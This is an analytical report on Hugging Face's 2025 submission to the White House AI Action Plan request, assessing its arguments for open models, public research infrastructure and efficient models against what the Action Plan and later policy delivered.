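# Hugging Face's 2025 response to the White House request on an AI Action Plan

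## The request, the submission and the Action Plan

On 14 March 2025 Hugging Face, a New York company that runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, sent the White House a document (the submission) with its recommendations for a coming national plan on artificial intelligence. It mainly asked for support for open AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and change. On 19 March the company published a summary on its blog (the post), titled *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025). The White House released the finished plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan), on 23 July 2025.

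### The call for comments

The Action Plan began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Joe Biden's AI order. In the new order, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to draw up a plan for doing so (Federal Register, 2025).

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public for ideas in a notice of 6 February, the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The notice listed about twenty possible topics, including chips, data centres, export controls and "open source development". OSTP encouraged people to suggest concrete policy actions. Anyone could respond by email or post, in at most fifteen pages, before midnight on 15 March.

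Sources give two different totals for the replies. On 20 March, five days after the deadline, the CCC Blog, which academic computer scientists run, reported 8,755. The law firm Mintz repeated that figure a day later in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, before the government had made any of the comments public. OSTP published them on 24 April, the date given in NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, counts 10,068 after removing duplicates and replies that did not address the request. Those removals can only have lowered the total, so the March figure must have been an incomplete early count. Neither the blog nor the law firm explains what was missing. The early count may have left out letters still in the post and emails not yet logged, but that is a guess.

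The vast majority of the ten thousand comments came from private individuals, according to a review by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some 755 came from companies, non-profits, professional associations, state and local governments and similar bodies, including Hugging Face, so the total overstates the competition it faced.

### The company and its interest

Hugging Face began in 2016. Developers upload models and datasets to its platform, and other people download them, adapt them and often upload the result. The company also writes free software for running models, including the Transformers and Diffusers libraries. In the submission, Hugging Face (2025) reported more than 1.5 million public models and 7 million users. By September 2026, NVIDIA put the platform at more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman signed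 the submission for the company.

Hugging Face would benefit if the government took its advice. Every open model needs a place where people can find it, which Hugging Face provides, but it can't host closed models because they stay on their developers' computers. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly $150 million. In Fortune's reading, Nvidia is paying mostly for a central position in open-source AI.

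Nvidia has its own reason to want open models to spread. Several of its largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, are designing chips to depend on it less. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) explains that Nvidia therefore sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. Nvidia was already an investor in Hugging Face when the company wrote to the White House, having joined a funding round in 2023. Hugging Face's founders reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 to keep their independence. In 2026 the chief executives of both companies signed a letter urging the government to support open models and not restrict them, according to Fortune (2026).

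Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face. It still aims to do so in the first half of 2027 and needs clearance from regulators, EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and to rival chips.

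Hugging Face's commercial interest is a reason to check the submission's evidence and look for omissions, though it does not make the argument wrong. The submission discusses the benefits of open models at length but not how people might misuse them.

### What "open" means

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. How open a model is depends first on whether its developer releases the weights, and then on whether the developer also releases the training data and code.

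The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. One example is Claude 3.7, the Anthropic model that Hugging Face used for comparison in March 2025. A customer's software sends questions to the model over the internet and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), which is why Hugging Face wrote of "API-only" products. The customer needs no special hardware, and the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. But the customer cannot run the model on a machine without a network connection or examine its weights, and can modify it only as far as the developer's service allows. If the developer retires that version, the customer loses access to it.

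Developers of open-weight models publish the model's weights. A current example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A hospital with the hardware to run such a model could use it without patient records leaving the building, train it further on its own material, and keep the same version for years. But the hospital could not find out what data the model was originally trained on. If the model did well on a medical exam, the hospital would have no sure way of telling whether the exam questions had been in that data. The developer also cannot recall a copy that somebody has downloaded.

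A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Hugging Face's example is OLMo 2, from the research institute AI2. A researcher can search its training data for a passage that the model repeats, look for leaked test questions, or retrain the model without part of the data to see what changes. Retraining takes a lot of computing power, so a university that lacks it benefits less from the openness.

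In the submission, Hugging Face called this last kind "maximally open". Elsewhere it used "open", "open-source" and "transparent" rather loosely, and much of the press calls any model with downloadable weights open source. This matters because some of the company's arguments depend on access to the training data, while others depend only on access to the weights. For example, it argued that openness helps security both because people can inspect the training data of maximally open models and because they can run open-weight models on isolated machines.

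### From three recommendations to sixteen requests

The post is short, with about a paragraph for each of three general recommendations. The submission follows the same three-part order under slightly different headings, but each part ends with a list of requests to the government. The first two lists have six requests each, and the third has four.

| Recommendation in the post | Requests in the submission |
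|---|---|
| Recognise open source and open science as fundamental to AI success | Fully implement and expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot; reserve some publicly funded computing power for open-source projects; widen access to data for open developers; help organisations in fields such as health and manufacturing to build their own systems; expand the role of the standards agency NIST in bringing experts together; support good data for testing models |
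| Prioritise efficiency and reliability | Fund research on efficient models; develop federal standards for measuring efficiency; promote the most efficient tool that does the job; share AI expertise between agencies; train organisations to evaluate the systems they buy; invest in tests that reflect the variety of real uses |
| Secure AI through open, traceable and transparent systems | Support strong documentation standards; build the government's capacity to develop its own secure systems; set up evaluation partnerships with companies that put open data and tools first; extend existing cybersecurity practice to AI |

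The post mentions no agency or federal programme apart from OSTP. In it, for example, Hugging Face wanted the government to prioritise "public research infrastructure", while the submission refers specifically to NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Hugging Face took part in the NAIRR pilot. The post also discusses the value of smaller models, but only the submission proposes a federal efficiency measure, modelled on the Energy Star label.

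Even the longer version gives little detail, although OSTP had asked for concrete actions. Hugging Face did not say how much money NAIRR should get, what share of public computing should go to open projects, or by when. It proposed tax incentives, of unspecified size and form, for organisations that contribute to public data repositories. A government could easily agree to requests this vague, and it would be difficult to establish later whether it had met them.

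The post and the submission are easy to confuse, and VentureBeat quoted several sentences from the post as the company's official submission. The texts differ in places, including in their descriptions of OlympicCoder, a small Hugging Face model. According to the post, it beats Claude 3.7 at complex coding tasks. In the submission, the company described it once as better at "complex math questions" and once as better at coding.

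### What other respondents wanted

The big American developers had other priorities. Anthropic (2025) put national security first and, in its own summary, expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. According to a comparison of submissions by Just Security, a law and policy forum, it wanted the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China and to aim for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Google began with investment and the energy supply. OpenAI (2025) opened its letter with Trump's sentence on American dominance and summarised its proposals as covering national security, infrastructure and energy, and the "freedom to innovate and learn". Google and OpenAI also wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. Hugging Face asked for none of this, and its submission doesn't mention China or export controls.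 It did discuss energy, but wanted models that use less power, while the others wanted a larger supply. On training data, OpenAI defended the use of copyrighted works as fair use and called this a matter of national security. Hugging Face wanted public datasets, and warned that publishers' licensing deals with closed developers, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, could lock out small open ones.

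Many other respondents also supported open-source AI, so the "stark contrast" that VentureBeat saw is fair only for the commercial leaders. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that a "multitude of entities" praised open-source AI in their comments. One was the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit whose submission, CDT (2025), carries the same date as Hugging Face's. In a passage that Just Security reproduces, it wanted America to remain "a home for open model development". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked the government to support the release of open models, datasets and tools. According to the CCC Blog's summary, the Computing Research Association wanted full funding for NAIRR and more research on efficient computing, which are similar to two of Hugging Face's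 requests. The case for open models and the public infrastructure around them therefore did not come only from Hugging Face, whose platform benefits from them.

### The Action Plan

Trump's order had put three officials in charge of the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser and director of OSTP; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. The White House plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, has three pillars: accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Open models have their own heading under the first pillar. The IAPP points out that the plan does not bind federal agencies, unlike the executive orders that accompanied it.

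On the day the Action Plan was released, Anthropic remarked that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response. They may have, but OSTP had required every respondent to let the government reuse its text without attribution, so the White House had no need to record whose ideas it took. With 10,068 responses submitted, almost any plan would have matched some of them. Agreement between the Action Plan and Hugging Face's response is therefore good evidence of what the government wanted to do, but weak evidence that Hugging Face persuaded it.

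## Open models and public research infrastructure

In its first recommendation, Hugging Face asked the government to recognise open source and open science as fundamental to American success in AI. It argued that even companies that keep their own models closed build on tools and research that others gave away, such as PyTorch, a free software library for training models, and published research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such resources cost the same to make however many people use them, so public money spent on shared resources can benefit many users.

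Both examples came from large companies, though. Facebook's researchers released PyTorch, and Google's published the transformer design. They are good evidence that open work is useful, but they don't show that the government has to pay for it. Hugging Face would also have to show that companies left to themselves will release too little. Its submission mostly explains why businesses like to use open models, since adapting one is cheaper than training a new one and leaves them less dependent on a single supplier. It doesn't explain why companies would release too few. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at AI2, gave part of that explanation in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, written the day the Action Plan came out. He thought America had few open models largely because companies gain little business value from releasing them.

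### The economic figures

Hugging Face cited three estimates of the benefit without naming the studies. All three are about open-source software in general, not AI models.

The response claims a "2000x multiplier effect", by which $4 billion invested in open systems "could potentially generate $8 trillion in value". Both amounts match rounded-down estimates in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The three economists estimated the cost of replacing open-source software that companies already use. Paying programmers to recreate the most widely used programs once would cost about $4.15 billion. If open source did not exist and every company had to write its own version of each program it uses, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion.

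Dividing $8 trillion by $4 billion gives 2,000, which is roughly the number of companies that share a typical program, with expensive programs counting for more. If a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it, writing it separately would cost them $2 billion in total, or 2,000 times the original cost. The ratio is not a return on investment. If it were, another $4 billion of spending would produce value equal to more than a quarter of America's annual output, which is not believable.

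Even as a measure of savings, $8.8 trillion is probably too high, because without free software many companies would buy a commercial product or do without, and few would write everything themselves. The estimate also covers programs that turned out to be popular, whereas a new government-funded project might attract thousands of users or hardly any.

Hugging Face also wrote that the average country would lose 2.2% of its GDP without any open-source contributions. The company did not specify the period, or whether countries would lose existing software or only new work.

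The third figure, €65 to 95 billion of European GDP in 2018, comes from a 2021 study by Fraunhofer ISI and OpenForum Europe for the European Commission. The EU's GDP, including Britain's, was about €16 trillion that year, so the contribution was around 0.5%. That is about a quarter of the 2.2% in Hugging Face's other claim, which suggests that the two studies measured different things. The European study also estimated that companies invested about €1 billion in open source that year, so the multiplier would be 65 to 95 on its figures.

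It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI models. Anyone can copy an open model for free, as with software, but someone has to pay for the computing power it uses to produce each answer. Models also go out of date quickly, while some open-source programs have been in use for decades. The studies make it plausible that shared tools are worth much more than they cost, but they do not estimate the value of open models.

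### What Hugging Face asked for

Four of the six requests under this recommendation would involve public money or new rules on data.

The first was to "fully implement and expand" the NAIRR pilot. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched the pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, datasets, models and software, and researchers and teachers apply for a share. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the results. One group used the computers to train a model that identifies farm pests, using more than 134 million images paired with descriptions. Another, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, tested whether an attacker could get AI coding assistants to insert malicious code while their output still looked normal.

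Projects like these need far less computing power than training a leading model. Lambert called NAIRR's small allocations to many researchers crucial, but he did not think they would produce great open models. Those require many chips in one place, and no university would have enough if the chips were divided among all of them.

Hugging Face's second request comes closer to addressing this problem. The company asked the government to reserve part of its publicly funded computing infrastructure for open-source AI projects, including those of small companies. But it did not define "open-source". If publishing the weights were enough, a company could train a model on public computers and still keep its data and methods secret. A stricter rule would give researchers more to work with but probably discourage some companies. The submission also doesn't mention that reserving time for open models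 leaves less for other researchers, such as climate scientists and chemists, unless the government buys more machines.

Hugging Face argued that the cost of good training data was approaching or exceeding the cost of the computing needed to train a frontier model, but gave no figures. It recommended public investment in open datasets and support for a project to digitise the Boston Public Library's public collections. It also wanted simpler legal procedures for sharing data, standard methods for anonymising records and managing consent, and "data trusts" for fields such as healthcare and climate science. A data trust is a body that looks after data on behalf of the people it concerns and decides who may use it. Hugging Face did not take a position on the hardest legal question, whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Library books whose copyright has expired avoid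 that question, but they cannot replace recent journalism or medical research as training data.

Fourth, Hugging Face asked for programmes to help organisations in healthcare, manufacturing and education develop AI systems for their own needs rather than depend entirely on general-purpose products from the big providers.

### What the White House put in the Action Plan

The Action Plan's section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives several reasons for supporting such models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government bodies often cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. Academic researchers need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Hugging Face had made much the same points.

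The White House added its own reason for supporting open models, which was that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research and so have "geostrategic value". It therefore said America needed leading open models "founded on American values". Hugging Face made a similar argument, that investment in open-source software would help America lead in setting global standards. It also used the phrase "American values" once, in its summary, though without naming China. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House told the standards agency NIST to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In July 2025, according to Interconnects, most startups that built on open models were already using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

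The White House also wrote that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. So it did not plan to make companies publish their weights, or to stop them. The section then recommends five actions:

1. Improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can get large amounts of it without signing long contracts.
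2. Work with leading technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot.
3. Build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR.
4. Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal spending on AI research.
5. Bring interested parties together, through a Commerce Department agency called the NTIA, to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

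Lambert wrote that a laboratory wanting 1,000 AI chips often had to commit to two or three years to get a low price. The White House had in mind markets for computing power like those that already exist for commodities such as oil. In a spot market, buyers pay today's price for immediate delivery. In a forward market, they agree on a price now for delivery later. If computing power traded this way, a university could buy three months of it for one experiment, and a company with spare chips could sell time on them.

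| Hugging Face's request | Closest actions in the Action Plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Expand NAIRR | More company resources for the pilot; a permanent organisation to run it | Close, but with no budget |
| Reserve public computing for open-source projects | A better financial market for computing | Same problem, different remedy; nothing reserved for open projects |
| Fund open datasets and make lawful sharing easier | Credit for researchers who release datasets; disclosure of some data from federally funded work; secure access to restricted federal data | Partial: mostly scientific and government data, with no tax incentives |
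| Help sectors build their own systems | NTIA meetings on open models; centres for testing AI tools; standards for fields such as healthcare | Partial: more about adopting AI than building it |

The testing centres, sector standards and actions on data are in other parts of the Action Plan. In March, Hugging Face had not asked for a new research plan.

### Reactions, and the question of influence

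Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models "unexpected", because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Lambert was pleased with the plan. He thought the White House had made a clear case for more investment in open models "for the right reasons", and noted that Biden's AI order had contained little about them. He regretted that the plan did not address immigration, since researchers were struggling to get visas even for conferences.

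The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was more reserved. Its *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* mostly summarises the recommendations and notes where the open-source community might take part. It also mentions that NAIRR had bipartisan support in Congress and that the organisation had backed NAIRR in its public comments.

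That support makes it hard to credit Hugging Face with the result. The AI Alliance, a coalition started by IBM and Meta that Hugging Face joined at its launch, also told OSTP that open-source AI was good for the economy and that the government should formally establish NAIRR. Lambert helped write AI2's response and had private discussions with White House staff. The administration had also decided to keep NAIRR before it released the Action Plan, as the NSF had committed in its 2026 budget request to continuing the pilot.

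The Action Plan leaves out some of Hugging Face's more distinctive ideas, such as reserved computing for open-source projects and tax incentives for sharing data. This is a little more evidence that the White House did not draw heavily on the company's response. The White House took up requests that many others had also made, though Hugging Face may still have helped by adding to the number of those requests.

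### What became of the five actions

The Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute, reviewed the Action Plan's first year in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine, and the institute could not verify progress on the other 33. Progress on the five actions on open models has been about as uneven.

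The government has not created a market for computing power. The Wilson Center reports that in August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up companies that would finance AI computing. These companies might bring in more money to build data centres, but that would not guarantee that a university could rent chips for three months at a fair price.

By its second anniversary, NAIRR had resources from 28 private contributors and 13 federal agencies and had supported more than 600 research teams, according to the NSF. By September 2026 it had supported about 900 teams and educators, but the number of outside partners has barely changed since the launch in 2024, when there were 25.

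The NSF has met the request for an organisation to run NAIRR. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR operations center with its counterpart at the University of Texas at Austin. The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will train users, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the computers, and build a single website where researchers can find and request resources. The NSF also expects it to move suitable parts of the pilot into a permanent service.

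The award comes to $7 million a year and pays for coordination and support, not for a large new supply of chips. In January 2023, the federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing and other resources. Hugging Face asked for NAIRR to be "fully" implemented. By the task force's estimate, NAIRR is still far from that, although donated computing makes up some of the difference.

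The NSF's budget is a bigger uncertainty. The White House asked Congress for $3.9 billion for the agency for 2026 and about $4 billion for 2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion that Congress provided for 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. In April 2026, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for 2027, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). AI was one of the few fields the administration wanted to spare in its 2026 request, so NAIRR may be fairly safe, but free computing time is of limited use to a laboratory that has lost the grant that pays its researchers.

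OSTP asked the public for ideas for the research plan in April 2025, before it had finished the Action Plan. It is unclear whether OSTP has published the research plan. The Wilson Center gives no status for it. OSTP's White House announcements from late July to early October 2026 include more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, but no AI research plan.

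Lambert welcomed the action calling for meetings on open models for smaller businesses, but expected it to be harder to carry out than the others. The Wilson Center's review does not mention any such meetings, and it is unclear whether the NTIA has held them.

Some of the most useful support for open models came from outside the five actions. In August 2025, three weeks after the Action Plan, the NSF and Nvidia announced a joint project, led by AI2, to build fully open models for science. The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project comes closest to what Hugging Face wanted from its second request, since public money is paying for models that come with their data and code. It also benefits AI2, Lambert's employer. The NSF has since announced $83 million in awards for research data infrastructure, which overlap with Hugging Face's request on datasets but are for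 science in general.

### The August 2026 technology strategy

A year after the White House found "geostrategic value" in open models, its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) did not mention open weights. The strategy lists 14 critical areas of technology, including AI, which has 12 subfields, among them foundation models, robotics and AI security. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) drew attention to the omission.

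The omission of open models does not show a change of policy. Openness is a way of releasing a model, not a separate technology, and the list includes foundation models, whether open or closed. The White House also wrote that the subfields are "not meant to be comprehensive" and promised more detailed plans for each area. Still, its officials had the Action Plan in mind, because they cite it on sharing information about AI security threats. If they regarded open models as an important way of competing with China, this was an obvious place to mention them.

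One passage in the strategy does resemble Hugging Face's request for public computing. The White House told agencies to let American companies, including small ones, use federal research facilities where possible, but only for work that serves national security. The companies would not have to share the results.

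## Smaller, cheaper and more reliable models

Hugging Face's second recommendation was about using models, while its first was mainly about building them. The company argued that AI is still too expensive for many small organisations and that electricity for data centres is becoming scarce. Smaller models made for a particular purpose cost less to run, so they could spread through the economy faster than large general ones. Hugging Face added that purpose-built models are easier to evaluate in the setting where people will use them, especially in high-risk fields such as healthcare.

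The argument about cost depends on how often people use a model. A developer trains a model once, but every word of every answer takes a new calculation with the weights, so running a popular model can use more energy in total than training it, as Hugging Face pointed out. A model with fewer weights generally needs less computing for each word.

### How to shrink a model

The submission lists three techniques: quantization, pruning and distillation.

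Quantization stores each weight less precisely. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software has to round each weight to one of those. For a model with 7 billion weights, the memory needed is:

- at 16 bits, 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes (GB), since a byte is 8 bits;
- at 4 bits, 7 billion × 4 = 28 billion bits, or 3.5 GB.

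A laptop with 8 GB of memory could hold the second version but not the first, though it would also need some memory for the text it is processing. Real files are a little larger. Hugging Face's own small model, OlympicCoder-7B, has 7.62 billion weights, according to the company's *Model Card for OlympicCoder-7B*. *Does Hugging Face's 7B Model Beat Claude 3.7?* (V, 2025) lists the full version at about 15 GB and a compressed one at 4.68 GB. The compressed file uses nearly 5 bits per weight, probably because such files usually keep some weights at higher precision.

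Rounding loses information, and rounding to 4 bits is riskier than rounding to 8, so users have to check that the smaller version still works. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, ran a Chinese model at 8 bits instead of 16 and reproduced the developer's published scores on a science test and a maths test.

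Pruning removes weights, or whole parts of the network, that contribute little to the answers. Developers then usually train the model a bit more to recover lost accuracy.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Hugging Face made OlympicCoder this way. It had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write nearly 100,000 solutions to problems from a programming contest website. It then trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on those solutions, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. Distillation is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, but somebody has to pay for the large model first. Both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Coder are Chinese, which neither the post nor the submission mentions.

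### OlympicCoder and OLMo 2

OlympicCoder was Hugging Face's main evidence that small open models can beat leading closed ones. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), shows that the test was in programming, so the submission's line about "complex math questions" is a mistake. The problems came from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. V reports that on Hugging Face's chart, OlympicCoder-7B scored 129 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.

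The small model earned about 22% of the 600 possible points, and Claude earned about 16%. None of the more than 40 models Hugging Face tested would have won a medal, though OpenAI's o1 came close to bronze. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that a version of its unreleased o3 passed the gold threshold on the same problems. OlympicCoder beat Claude 3.7 on this test but was not ahead of closed models in general.

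The submission also describes the result too broadly, as better "coding performance". Olympiad problems are short, self-contained puzzles, unlike the large existing programs that most programmers spend their time changing. Hugging Face trained OlympicCoder on contest problems, and the model was less impressive on other tasks. In the release, Hugging Face gives the example of a model that answered "What is 1+1?" correctly and then added a Python function for adding two numbers.

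A small model can still be expensive to run. OlympicCoder writes long reasoning before it answers, and Hugging Face generated 50 attempts at every part of every problem. V ran the model on a rented chip and gave up on trying more than one prompt because it took so long.

Two closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, have since scored 100% on Vals AI's test, which covers three years of the olympiad and uses a different set-up.

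Both of Hugging Face's texts wrongly say that OLMo 2 matches OpenAI's o1-mini. AI2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), published the day before Hugging Face sent its submission, says the model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Hugging Face may have confused two similar names, but OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length about maths and programming, whereas GPT-4o mini was its cheap general model. AI2 qualified its comparison by noting that GPT-4o mini had lost many points on some tests because of formatting problems. In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, Lambert, who worked on OLMo 2, compared it with OpenAI's original GPT-4, which was then two years old.

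OLMo 2 was still a good example of what Hugging Face wanted. *mlx-community/OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct-4bit* (Willison, 2025) describes how a programmer ran a 4-bit version on a Mac after a 17 GB download. A fully open model that runs on a personal computer and beats GPT-4o mini would have been useful to many small organisations in March 2025.

### How far behind open models are

Hugging Face wrote in March 2025 that open models had "caught up to" closed ones and in some cases surpassed them. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are still months behind.

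The newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each leading open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first public closed model to have reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI lists its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, and CAISI has measured individual Chinese models.

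| Date | Source | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The two tests cover different skills, so leaked questions may not fully explain why GLM-5.2 trails on only the private test.

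The testing company Artificial Analysis found something similar when it revised its index in autumn 2026 and kept many of the questions secret. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026). Artificial Analysis also made the tests more like real use, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase. But Lambert, who has long argued for open models, told reporters he thought the old ranking had overrated them. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate.

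Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. These models are often large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, those weights would take up 1,400 GB, 400 times as much as the 7-billion-weight model above. A small clinic could not run Kimi K3 on its own machines, so it would have to rent the model from a hosting company and send patient data outside the building.

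Closed developers also sell small models, such as GPT-4o mini, so the case for small models is separate from the case for open models, although the submission tends to treat them as one. The two overlap for organisations that want to run a model on their own equipment, because the model must be open and small enough for that equipment.

The trend is good for these organisations. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. Open models are also cheaper to rent. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* reported that the best open model was 60% of the price of the leading closed model and three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla supports open-source AI and used the index from before its revision, so the price is better evidence than the three-point gap.

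### The figures on energy, returns and errors

Hugging Face supported its recommendation with several other figures, and most of them prove less than the argument needs.

The first is a forecast, which Hugging Face attributes to the International Energy Agency, that data centres could use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2026. That would be double the 2022 level and equal to Japan's total demand. The forecast covers all data centre activity, including file storage and video streaming, so it does not measure what AI uses. It also can't show how much electricity smaller models would save. If each answer costs less, people may ask for more, and total electricity use could still rise.

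Hugging Face also reported that 51% of surveyed companies using open-source AI tools saw a positive return on investment, compared with 41% of those not using them. This is only a correlation, and the ten-point difference could arise because companies that choose open-source tools have more engineers or started using AI earlier. "Tools" can also mean software such as PyTorch rather than open models.

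Use of open models is hard to measure. OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach models from many suppliers, publishes some figures, but they cover only part of the market. They exclude companies that run DeepSeek on their own computers, which is the kind of use Hugging Face wanted to encourage. VnExpress reports that Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, used the figures to estimate that a single rack of Nvidia servers costing $6–7 million could have handled nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on 27 October 2026, which is very little for such a famous model.

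Hugging Face cited error rates "as high as 19%" in some healthcare uses of AI and concluded that specialised sectors need tailored systems. The submission does not give doctors' error rate for the same work or specify whether the AI errors came from general or specialised models. If they came from specialised models, the figure would count against the recommendation.

Hugging Face also called locally hosted open models more reliable "by design" because their version does not change. But they also keep making the same mistakes, and users have to install any improvements themselves.

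### Efficiency and the Action Plan

The White House agreed with Hugging Face that slow adoption was holding AI back. Hugging Face was worried about small companies that could not afford AI, whereas the White House was concerned above all with large, established organisations. In the Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, it blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, which cheaper models would do little to fix.

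The Action Plan includes almost nothing that Hugging Face requested on efficiency. The company wanted federal funding for research on models that need less computing and energy to run, including ways to transfer the abilities of large models to "drastically smaller" ones. The Action Plan offers neither this funding nor an efficiency rating like Energy Star.

Instead, the White House planned to produce more electricity. It wrote that AI requires "vastly greater energy generation than we have today" and that China had expanded its grid while American capacity had stagnated since the 1970s. Its recommendations include exempting some data centre projects from detailed environmental review, offering federal land for data centres and their power plants, keeping existing power plants open, and connecting new geothermal and nuclear plants. The recommendation closest to efficiency is to look for ways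 for large users to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. A data centre could do that by moving work to another hour, without using any less electricity per answer.

A country can build power plants and also fund research on efficient models. The research would cost little compared with the plants, so omitting it looks like a missed opportunity.

The energy rating would be harder to get right. Energy Star labels work for refrigerators because they all do much the same job, but models differ in what they can do, and the energy used per answer depends on the chips, the length of the answer and how many people are using the system at once. A rating based on size would have made OlympicCoder look more efficient than it was, because it needed long reasoning and many attempts to get its score. A useful rating would have to measure the energy used per task completed to a given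 standard, and Hugging Face did not suggest how to do that.

Hugging Face also wanted agencies to use the most efficient tool that meets their needs. The White House planned a purchasing system that would let agencies choose among several models and customise them, but did not tell them to consider efficiency. It also wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from "frontier language models" to have access to them. These models are usually the largest and most expensive.

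### Evaluation and NIST

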